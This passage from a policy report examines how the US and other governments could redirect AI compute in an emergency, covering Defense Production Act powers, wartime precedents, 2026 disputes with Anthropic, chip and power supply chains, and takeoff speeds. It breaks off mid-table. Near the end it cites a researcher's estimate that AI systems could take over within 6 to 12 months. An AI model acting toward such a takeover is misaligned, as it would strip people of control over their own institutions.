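The stopgap law that extended the Defense Production Act also bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026. Until Congress passes a full budget, officials could therefore have the authority to order a new AI program but no money to pay for it.

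### Applying the Act to the four tasks

Priority access to an existing model is the easy case, because the company already sells the product. The likely dispute is over terms of use, because a company may normally reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms. Anthropic's terms, for instance, have ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic could argue that a model without those limits is a different product, and the government could argue that it is the same model under a different contract. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government's argument.

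These powers are less suited to stopping a training run. The priority power lets the government make a company do government work first, but not forbid it from using its remaining chips for other work. The allocation power might allow that, since allocating aluminum also meant telling some manufacturers they could have none. By the same reasoning, the president could try to reserve large data centers for inference. No court has ruled on such an order.

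Forcing several companies to pool their compute would rely on the same untested power. Companies willing to pool it could use the antitrust protection instead, but arranging that takes time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement with medical suppliers for the covid-19 pandemic took effect in August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began.

AI companies do safety research mostly for themselves and don't sell it as a service, so the default rule would let them refuse an order to do more. The government may have an easier route, because cloud companies sell computing time to almost anyone. An agency could hire a research team, or pay an AI company's own team under an ordinary contract, and then place a rated order for computing time with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This would bring much of the task under the well-established power. The government still wouldn't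 get a company's secret weights or its unwilling researchers, but much safety research can use other models.

The government's case is weakest when it orders a company to retrain a model, for example to remove its refusals to help with certain weapons. A retrained model looks much more like a new product than the old model on new terms. The government can argue from the text of the Act, which defines services to include developing critical technology. Rozenshtein's nearest comparison is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to order. The government would have a stronger case here, because the law in those cases, unlike the Act, gave it no specific power to compel production. But a company could claim that its training choices are a form of speech, and that the order forces it to express values it rejects. Courts have not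 settled whether that claim is right.

### Steel mills, gold mines and compensation

The president cannot simply take a data center without clear authority from Congress. President Truman tested this limit during the Korean War when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, hours before a national steel strike. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. The companies sued, and a district judge ruled for them on April 29. The Supreme Court agreed, six to three, on June 2 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

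Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case still guides the courts. Under it, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when he acts against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. In the steel case, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Congress also let the DPA's power to requisition property expire in 1953. A court could infer from that that Congress doesn't want presidents seizing data centers, although letting a power lapse is less definite than voting it down. Congress could remove the problem by quickly passing an emergency law.

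The Supreme Court decided the steel case 55 days after the seizure, which was extremely fast for that court. A trial court can issue a temporary order within days. If an AI emergency lasted only a few weeks, the first judge's decision on whether to pause a seizure would probably matter more than the final ruling.

The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Owners can sue for the money afterward, so this requirement rarely delays a taking that Congress has authorized, but it can make the taking expensive. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court decided in 1949 that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as rent. If the government took over an AI company's chips, the company would make the same claim, and its lost customers would be worth far more.

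Stopping an activity can be much cheaper for a government than taking it over. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines, hoping the miners would dig copper instead. The owners sued for compensation, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. By that reasoning, the government might owe nothing for ordering a pause in AI training but a great deal for using the same chips itself.

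Model weights are an unusual case because the company still has its model after the government takes a copy, but it could lose much of the model's value if the copy leaked. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay, but no court has valued a set of weights.

### The demands of 2026

The US government tried several ways of directing AI companies in 2026, starting with an ultimatum. On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until February 27 to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If it refused, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act and to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. As Rozenshtein points out, it is hard to argue that a product is both a danger to the armed forces and so essential that the law must compel its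 sale.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued on March 9, and on March 26, 30 days after the ultimatum, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. None of this tested the DPA, because the Pentagon never issued an order under it. The ultimatum failed to change Anthropic's terms, but the government found a willing competitor in three days. Finding a replacement would be much harder if the government needed one particular model, or if all the companies had refused together.

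In June the government used export-control law instead. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, and ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). An executive order directs officials but cannot create powers over companies that Congress hasn't granted, so the directive's legal force came from export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as a letter requiring a license before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered the company's own foreign staff. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government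 did not publish the letter.

That same day, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company probably had no quick way to tell which users were American. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive 18 days later, on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A directive like this controls who can use a model and would not by itself stop a training run, but it could slow the next model considerably by shutting out the company's foreign researchers.

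The White House accord of September 29 was voluntary and is only morally binding, so presumably no court will enforce it. It does not specify how much compute must be moved, so nobody can yet measure how quickly it works.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, seems to have got at least some AI companies to pause research by asking them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The private talks began in the summer, and the government asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did.

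In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies said they were restricting the use of their models to find such weaknesses, but they did not announce a pause in research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published two days later, cites two unnamed people who say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. One of them says Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's nearly stopped in November. Both accounts could be true, since a company can pause research without announcing it, but the evidence for the pause still comes from anonymous sources.

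| Demand | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, February 24: drop two limits on use | Anthropic refused | 3 days, without compliance |
| Commerce Department, June 12: keep foreign nationals off two models | Anthropic switched both off for everyone | Same day |
| White House, September 29: sign an accord on controls | Six companies signed | No result to measure |
| NSA, date not public: pause cryptography research | Anthropic reportedly paused by October, Google in November | A few months at most |

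The two demands that got clear results were for companies to stop doing something, while the only demand for a company to supply its product on new terms failed. These are only four cases from one year, and a company might well agree to new work that it found less objectionable than surveillance or weapons. Still, the pattern fits the 1940s, when the government could end car production within weeks but had to wait many months for aircraft.

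The NSA's request also suggests that informal pressure can work without a clear legal basis. VandeHei reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Companies may comply because they agree with the aim or because they want to avoid something worse. Sam Altman, for one, has said publicly that the government is right to make the decisions about code-breaking research.

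Turning such a request into a rule could cause more delay. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work, along with a right to see significant findings first. New clearances would take months, and foreign researchers could lose access to their own results. One of the sources complained that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

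### Who has to agree

A large AI site can have many more owners, operators and customers than Willow Run, which had one of each. At OpenAI's data center campus in Abilene, Texas, Lancium controls the land and the power connection. Crusoe developed the buildings with outside investors and lenders. Oracle leases the buildings and supplies the Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle. Someone who wants to change what those chips do may have to deal with several of these companies, depending on the change.

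| Party | What it controls | When its agreement matters |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Weights, research staff and the use of its rented chips | Whenever the task needs its models or people |
| Cloud provider | Servers and contracts with tenants | When chips move from one tenant to another |
| Chip owner or lender | The chips themselves, often as security for a loan | When someone moves the hardware or stops paying rent |
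| Shareholders | Election of the board | When someone buys or merges the company |
| Customers | Contracts for a certain level of service | When the company cuts their service |

OpenAI could probably use a tenth of its rented capacity for government work without anyone else's permission. The chips would stay where they were and the rent would continue. Only the computing jobs would change. If the government wanted Oracle to give the same chips to another laboratory, Oracle would have to break its contract with OpenAI or negotiate its way out. Oracle's lenders would also want to know who was going to pay. As with Colossus 1, even a short lease could commit the chips to one customer for months.

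A DPA order would help with several of these contracts at once because it would protect the company against claims for damages. Customers who lost service could not successfully sue the company for obeying the order. But the order would not repay a loan, and a data center owner whose tenant had stopped paying could go bankrupt while its machines were doing work of national importance, so the government would need to take over the rent payments as well as the chips.

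Tenants can also claim compensation when the government takes property they rent. In 1945 General Motors won a Supreme Court case over a Chicago warehouse it rented, which the Army had taken for part of the lease. The Court said that the price should reflect what a short-term tenant would pay and take into account the cost of moving out. Laboratories that rent most of their compute would have a similar claim.

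Shareholders are less of an obstacle than they might seem. American courts give directors wide freedom to accept contracts they honestly think are good for the company, and that freedom plainly covers obeying a valid order. A board that gave away a large share of the company's compute could be sued, but the case would last much longer than the emergency.

The quickest transfers are therefore those that leave every contract in place and change only the jobs the chips run. These transfers need the laboratory's cooperation, the only item in the table that money and court orders can't fully replace.

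### China's mobilization law

China's government can legally do much of what an American president cannot. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature can declare a mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. Officials can then requisition facilities and goods from companies and individuals, who may not refuse. The state must return what it borrows and pay for losses. A large data center seems to fall well within these terms.

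The government seldom needs a law this drastic. It licenses public AI services, owns the big banks and telephone companies, and has Communist Party committees inside many private firms. But even in China, changing how a company works can take much longer than stopping its plans. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Reorganizing Ant took until July 2023, when regulators signaled the end of the process with a fine of about \$1 billion.

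Leaders would hesitate to invoke the mobilization law early, when it could help most, because a formal declaration would alarm other countries. Requisitioning a cluster also doesn't connect it to a distant one, rewrite software for a different chip, or supply accelerators that the country has been unable to buy. Officials could get access to a private data center sooner than their American counterparts, but their engineers would face the same technical work as American engineers.

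### The debate over public ownership

Some people think the government should own the leading AI projects outright. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no state would leave such an important technology to startups.

The most practical argument for public ownership is that an owner doesn't have to negotiate. If the state owned a laboratory and its chips, officials could move compute to safety research without defining it precisely enough for an auditor to check. They could also slow down without worrying about revenue. The takeover of the railroads in the First World War offers some support for this argument. President Wilson announced on December 26, 1917, that the government would take control of them, and it did two days later.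 Officials then pooled the companies' freight cars and terminals, which the owners had struggled to do themselves. Most railroad managers stayed in their jobs. Wilson also had the statutory authority that Truman lacked, because a 1916 law had already given him the power to take control.

Federal control of the railroads was also expensive. It lasted until March 1920, more than a year after the fighting stopped, and the Treasury lost over a billion dollars. Buying out the owners of even one leading AI company would cost hundreds of billions. Its researchers might then quit, and they would be harder to replace than railroad engineers. If a laboratory lost its best hundred people, the government could lose much of what it had paid for.

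There is also a political objection, which may be the strongest. The state would control the most capable AI systems as well as the army and the police, and fewer people outside it could refuse to go along. In February 2026 the government wanted AI without a contractual ban on mass surveillance. Anthropic could decline and go to court because it was a separate company. Managers at a state laboratory would have had much less room to do that. Supporters can answer that a private company with the same systems would be dangerous too, and that voters can at least remove a government. The point about elections is fair, but they offer little help if the dangerous decisions come between them.

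Security experts also doubt that public control could contain the knowledge. Commenting on the NSA's plans, the cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. This objection is strongest for mathematics, which needs little equipment once somebody has the idea, and weaker for training the largest models, because the chips are scarce and hard to hide.

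One compromise would be to follow the wartime arrangement, in which the government usually bought the plant without taking over the company. The government could own a few large data centers, let AI companies run them, and rent out most of the capacity in normal times on leases that allowed it to reclaim the chips within a day. The companies would keep their staff, and officials would avoid most of the disputes over seizure and compensation. But this would add computing capacity rather than redirect what already exists, so the government would have to start building well before it needed the chips.

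## Supply chains, power and data centers abroad

New data centers take years to build, partly because much of their equipment is imported, but switching installed chips to other work requires no imports. People who expect global supply chains to slow an AI mobilization often don't distinguish between building new data centers and redirecting existing chips.

Economists would separate them into a stock and a flow. A stock is the amount of something that exists at a given moment, such as the accelerators installed in a country today. A flow is the amount that arrives or leaves over a period, such as the accelerators delivered each month. If a country starts the year with $K$ working accelerators, loses a share $f$ of them to faults and installs $N$ new ones, it ends the year with

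$$K_{\text{next}} = (1 - f)K + N$$

Redirection uses $K$, which is already in the country, whereas expansion depends on $N$, chips that mostly come from Taiwan. If all deliveries stopped tomorrow, a government could still get 50,000 chips for safety research this week, but not the 27 million H100 equivalents in Berg and Ho's estimate.

Some redirection needs imports. A site built for inference may need new network switches before it can train a large model, and every large cluster uses up spare parts. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), American companies regularly buy circuit boards, liquid cooling equipment and optical transceivers (which link servers by fiber) from Chinese suppliers. A data center with a few months of spares could complete a short project without those deliveries but would need them for a long one.

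### From order to working accelerator

American companies such as Nvidia usually design new accelerators. A design takes two or three years, so a government in a hurry would order an existing model. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors for most of the leading accelerators, mainly in Taiwan. It prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind.

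Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory stacks in a step called advanced packaging. Other companies build the finished accelerators into servers and ship them to data centers.

The times below are rough industry norms for an existing design.

| Step | Main location | Wait with a reserved place in the queue | Time to add capacity |
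|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | None | More than a year |
| Processor fabrication | Taiwan | 3 to 5 months | 2 to 4 years for a new factory |
| Memory | South Korea | About 6 months | 2 years or more |
| Packaging | Taiwan | About 1 month | 7 to 9 months or more for equipment |
| Servers and delivery | Several countries | 1 to 2 months | Months |
| Site with power and cooling | Host country | None, if a powered hall is ready | About 2 years in the United States, then another to fill it |

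TSMC can make the processors at the same time as SK Hynix makes the memory, so a buyer with reserved production capacity and an empty, powered data center hall might have working servers in eight or nine months. Memory is the slowest step for that buyer, while a buyer without a hall usually waits longest for the site. Building the new factories needed to greatly increase the world's chip output may take even longer.

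### The queue for memory

Few buyers can reserve production capacity at short notice. Epoch AI found that in 2025, AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (by value) and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. TSMC could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer phone processors, but that would help little without more memory and packaging.

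The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed over time. Packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. The consultancy newsletter techsoda argues in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* that memory has become the tighter limit, and cites a projection that the packaging shortfall will narrow from about 20 percent in early 2026 to 10 percent by the end of the year. Packaging and TSMC's most advanced fabrication were both still in short supply in September, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Chen (2026) had reported in July, in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, that manufacturers of packaging equipment needed at least seven to nine months to deliver it.

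Memory buyers have already claimed much of the next two years' output. In October, SK Hynix had long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in both 2027 and 2028, and warned that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani (2026), *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive had already predicted that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach (2026), *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Memory makers had settled much of their 2027 allocation by August, according to industry sources (Han (2026), *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). The signed contracts are better evidence than SK Hynix's forecast for 2030, which deserves some suspicion because a memory maker benefits when customers fear a shortage.

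A government could skip the queue by taking accelerators that other customers have ordered. US law doesn't bind a memory factory in South Korea, but Nvidia is an American company, so an order under the Defense Production Act could put the US government first in line for its finished products. The wait might then fall to a few weeks. The order wouldn't increase supply, so other buyers would lose every chip the government gained.

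### Building a site and powering it

The best recent estimates of construction times come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The paper gives the time a major developer needs to get the first chips running in a 100-megawatt data center, and assumes that reaching full operation takes another year everywhere.

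| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22, before any delay from the war with Iran |
| United States | 24 (18 with on-site power, 30 with a grid connection) |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

An American data center takes about 36 months to reach full operation and 24 to produce its first useful output, compared with 31 and 18 for a new aircraft assembly plant in the Second World War. The comparison is a little unfair to today's builders, because the American projects in the sample averaged only 13 months with on-site power and 25 on the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised both figures, partly out of caution and partly because the queues have grown. But their count leaves out early land permitting and planning.

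Some projects go much faster. The first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene was running after 13 to 16 months, depending on the source, and Amazon's data center for Anthropic in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts within 18 months. Both had cooperative local authorities. At Abilene, the state approved on-site gas turbines within two weeks of the application.

Power is the usual cause of delay. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and users, are mostly made to order. In North America they take more than two years to arrive on average, and sometimes as many as five. A company can avoid waiting for the grid by generating its own electricity, but large gas turbines also take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold out through 2028. The American Security Project estimates that about 60 percent of the data center capacity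 planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026.

Offering developers more money would not speed this up much, because they mostly lack permits, grid connections and equipment. They already have a strong financial reason to hurry. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, and the owner would rather pay double for electricity than wait that long.

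One of the quickest ways governments can help data centers get power is to connect sites that can cut their demand at peak times, which needs little new equipment. Grids have to be large enough for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those sites cut their demand 1 percent of the time. An AI company could do this fairly easily by pausing research jobs.

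### What the energy determinations produced

The US government has also tried to increase the supply of equipment. On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed five determinations under Section 303 of the Defense Production Act, part of its Title III financing powers. They cover grid equipment, large energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas.

A determination is a formal finding that allows an agency to spend money in certain ways. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), published in the Federal Register, covers grid equipment, including transformers, power lines and circuit breakers. The president finds that this equipment is essential to national defense, that industry can't supply enough in time without help, and that Section 303 is the best way to provide that help. He also waives the section's usual requirements, citing the national energy emergency he declared in January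 2025. The Department of Energy can then use Title III to make loans, promise purchases and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, give grants and make equity investments. A promise to buy 200 transformers, for example, might persuade a manufacturer to expand its factory, but the manufacturer would still have to build the extension and train the workers.

The determinations came with no projects, budgets or timetables, as ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* noted at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* calls them only a first step and notes that President Biden issued a similar determination on transformers in June 2022. The most obvious source of money was $1 billion that Congress appropriated in 2025, though the Pentagon may already have committed part of it.

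In its first large award, in June, the Department of Energy offered up to $500 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and a coal export terminal in California (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*, 2026). Grid projects followed in the autumn. The department promised up to $150 million for a 223-mile power line (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project*, 2026) and up to $50 million for better conductors and monitoring on existing lines (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). The work on existing lines should add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, slightly less than Colossus 1 uses, and will take 48 months.

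By the end of October, the department had announced up to $700 million in awards, most of it for coal. None of the three announcements was for a transformer factory. A separate $237 million offer is meant to support the supply of grid components, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026) does not describe it as Defense Production Act money. For comparison, the largest American technology companies expected to spend about $670 billion on data centers in 2026. The determinations may help the grid in the 2030s, but a government that needed more compute within a year would get almost nothing from them.

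### Replacing a lost import: rubber

The wartime United States depended much less on foreign factories. It made most of its own steel and machine tools but imported some of the metals for steel alloys. Rubber was the main exception. About 90 percent of the country's natural rubber came from Southeast Asia, and Japan captured the main plantations there in early 1942.

Americans used roughly 775,000 tons of rubber in 1941. In September 1942 a committee led by the financier Bernard Baruch reported that the country had 578,000 tons left on July 1 and could expect to import only 53,000 more by the end of 1943. Military and other essential users would need 842,000 tons in that time, even with nothing set aside for private car tires. Synthetic rubber had to make up the 211,000-ton shortfall.

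Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber. A German company had developed a general-purpose type from two chemicals, butadiene and styrene, but American factories produced only a few hundred tons of it in 1941. That year the government ordered four small plants with a combined planned capacity of 40,000 tons. Twelve days after Pearl Harbor, the big tire companies and Standard Oil of New Jersey agreed to share their patents and research. They settled on a common recipe in March 1942, and Firestone made the first bale in April.

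Large-scale output took much longer. The new plants made less than 4,000 tons of general-purpose rubber in 1942. Production of all synthetic types rose to about 230,000 tons in 1943 and 760,000 in 1944, nearly matching the country's total annual rubber use before the war. The government paid for about 50 plants to achieve this, and manufacturers still needed some natural rubber for heavy truck and aircraft tires.

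The remaining stock of 578,000 tons of rubber covered most of the two-year gap, and without it the synthetic plants would have come too late. The government also rationed tires, lowered the speed limit to 35 miles an hour and extended gasoline rationing to the whole country in December 1942, mainly to reduce tire wear.

Replacing Taiwan's chips would probably take longer than replacing Malaya's rubber did. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. In 2025, processors made in Arizona for Nvidia still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Making the chips entirely in the United States would also require a domestic source of memory and many more lithography machines from the Netherlands. The rubber companies had to scale up a known recipe, whereas a new chip factory has to get thousands of precise steps right before most of its chips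 work.

### How long the installed chips would last

Compute is a more convenient stock than rubber in one respect, because a chip can run a million jobs without being used up. It does eventually fail, though. During Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run, about 220 of the stoppages came from faults in the accelerators or their memory. With 16,384 chips in the cluster, the yearly fault rate would be

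$$f \approx \frac{220}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 0.09$$

Nine percent a year is probably too high an estimate of permanent chip losses, since technicians can often reset or repair a faulty chip. It could be too low for an aging fleet without spare parts. At 9 percent a year, a country that installed no new chips would lose less than 1 percent of its existing ones in a month.

Newer chips would reduce the fleet's value much sooner than breakdowns would. The table compares a fleet that gets no replacements with a rival fleet whose compute doubles every year.

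| Time without new chips | Share of chips still working | Compute relative to the rival, starting from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% | 94% |
| 6 months | 95% | 67% |
| 1 year | 91% | 46% |
| 2 years | 83% | 21% |
| 4 years | 69% | 4% |

If the rival's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for takeoff, the relative figure after a year would be 23 percent. A blockade would hardly affect a two-month project, but the blockaded side would lose a four-year race.

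The last column assumes that the rival still gets new chips, but whether it does depends on why the supply stopped. A war over Taiwan would cut off nearly everyone, so existing fleets would keep most of their relative value. China makes some accelerators, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its 2025 production at only 1 to 4 percent of the American level. The United States might therefore keep its lead in compute for several years after losing Taiwan's factories, though neither side could expand as planned.

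Owners normally replace chips well before they break. The Carnegie model assumes replacement every four years, so keeping a fleet the same size means replacing a quarter of its chips each year. In an emergency, owners could postpone replacement. The old chips would still work but would do less computing than new ones with the same electricity.

### Compute on foreign soil

The United States has most of the world's installed compute but doesn't make most of the chips. It had about 75 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, compared with about 14 percent for China and less than 5 percent for the European Union, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. South Korea, which makes most of the memory, had no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating. These shares are more than a year old and new sites have opened since, but changing the ranking would take an enormous building program.

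Ownership is even more concentrated. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and American companies run many of the data centers in other countries. A government can easily stop foreign-owned chips on its territory the same day by cutting the power or sending police to close the building. This gives the host some bargaining power. If a country hosted even a few percent of the world's compute, a believable threat to switch it off could seriously harm the owners and their customers.

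Using the chips for the host's own purposes is much harder. Suppose a European government seizes a data center with 50,000 Nvidia accelerators that belongs to an American cloud company. The owner can lock the administrators' accounts from abroad and delete any model weights stored on site. The government's engineers would have to wipe the servers, install their own software and run a model whose weights anyone can download. That might take weeks on familiar Nvidia chips and much longer on Google's TPUs. The site would also lose the owner's technical support and probably its supply of spare parts.

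A host country would do better to ask for access before a data center is built. Many developers value speed enough to accept an unwelcome condition in return for a quick permit and grid connection. The state could, for example, require a tenth of the site's capacity at an agreed price within 24 hours of declaring an emergency. But access to chips doesn't bring access to the best models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 after the American export directive, a local data center would not have kept the model available.

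Companies that rent compute abroad can switch it to new work as quickly as any other renter, and their home government can order them to do so. Chinese companies, for example, have reportedly rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The Chinese government could order such a company to use the chips for state work, and its engineers could make the switch from China. The company renting out the chips, Malaysia or the United States could then try to cut off access. Rented foreign compute is therefore useful for quick, uncontroversial tasks but a poor choice for work the host country might oppose.

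Chips abroad are also harder to defend. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Washington could have ordered Amazon to run different work at those sites, but the order would not have kept them running. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American data centers in other countries.

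Governments without large foreign-owned sites still have some computers of their own. JUPITER, a European public supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators, and Britain's Isambard-AI has more than 5,000. Their owners could switch them to urgent research within days, much as the members of the 2020 computing consortium did. JUPITER has about a ninth as many accelerators as Colossus 1. Its accelerators would be enough for a serious safety research program but far too few to train a leading model.

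Countries that make the equipment have slower influence. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, existing clusters would keep their capacity, and companies would feel the shortage only as new deliveries stopped arriving over the following months. A Dutch ban on exporting new lithography machines would take even longer to matter, because TSMC could keep using the ones it has. The Netherlands could disrupt production sooner by stopping ASML's engineers from servicing those machines.

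In January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, the United States and Britain set up a Combined Raw Materials Board to divide scarce supplies such as rubber and tin. The closest current equivalent is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments promise to cooperate on chips, minerals, energy and data centers, but they name no quantities or deadlines. If a crisis cut the supply of accelerators, the governments would first have to agree on how to divide what was left.

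## Government lead times against the speed of AI progress

General Motors took eight months to finish its first Wildcat fighter, which was still useful because the war lasted another three years. An AI emergency might be over in eight months. Whether a government can act in time depends on how quickly AI improves once it does most of the work of improving itself.

### How AI research could speed itself up

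AI companies improve their models by adding chips and by developing better software, which includes training methods and data as well as code. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once. A sudden acceleration is therefore more likely to come from software.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how AI progress could speed itself up. The paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and the AI policy research group GovAI. As models improve, they do more of the research and do it faster, which leads to still better models. Anthropic reported that AI did 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If AI matched expert researchers at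 today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of such researchers.

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas go first. Chan and colleagues weigh the two effects in a growth model, where $A$ is the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of software quality is

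$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers contribute, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and fades if it is smaller. Averages from three areas of AI research put $\lambda$ at 1.40 and $\beta$ at 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate, nine doublings take

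$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Taken literally, the same calculation gives infinite speed less than two months later, so it can't hold for long. The evidence behind it is also thin. In two of the three research areas, the 90 percent range for the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The data come from years when companies were adding chips rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The estimates also mostly leave out post-training, which could make them too low.

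Other obstacles could slow research even if ideas stay plentiful. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't sustain the acceleration if useful tests have to grow along with the largest models, though it might if small tests predict large results well enough. Training runs can also last three months or more, regardless of how many AI researchers there are. Some tasks may stay hard to automate, such as inventing new methods, which models did poorly at in Epoch AI's tests. If a tenth of the work had to stay at human speed, research as a whole could never go more than ten times faster.

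### How long takeoff might last

Published estimates of takeoff use different start and end points. The 18 months in Gan's model come from the AI Futures Project, which gave the figure "for the sake of example" while discussing risk limits.

The same group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was faster, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, this takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. A later update raised the figure to about 75 percent.

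Tom Davidson's simple model, from the research group Forethought, puts superintelligence about a year after November 2026 if software improvements alone can keep the acceleration going (summarized in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers technology in general and argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

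The shortest estimate is from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect human-level AI quite soon, but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. She would measure takeoff by how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year, counted in years at the old human pace. Someone could expect a very fast takeoff in software but a slow one by that measure.

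| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
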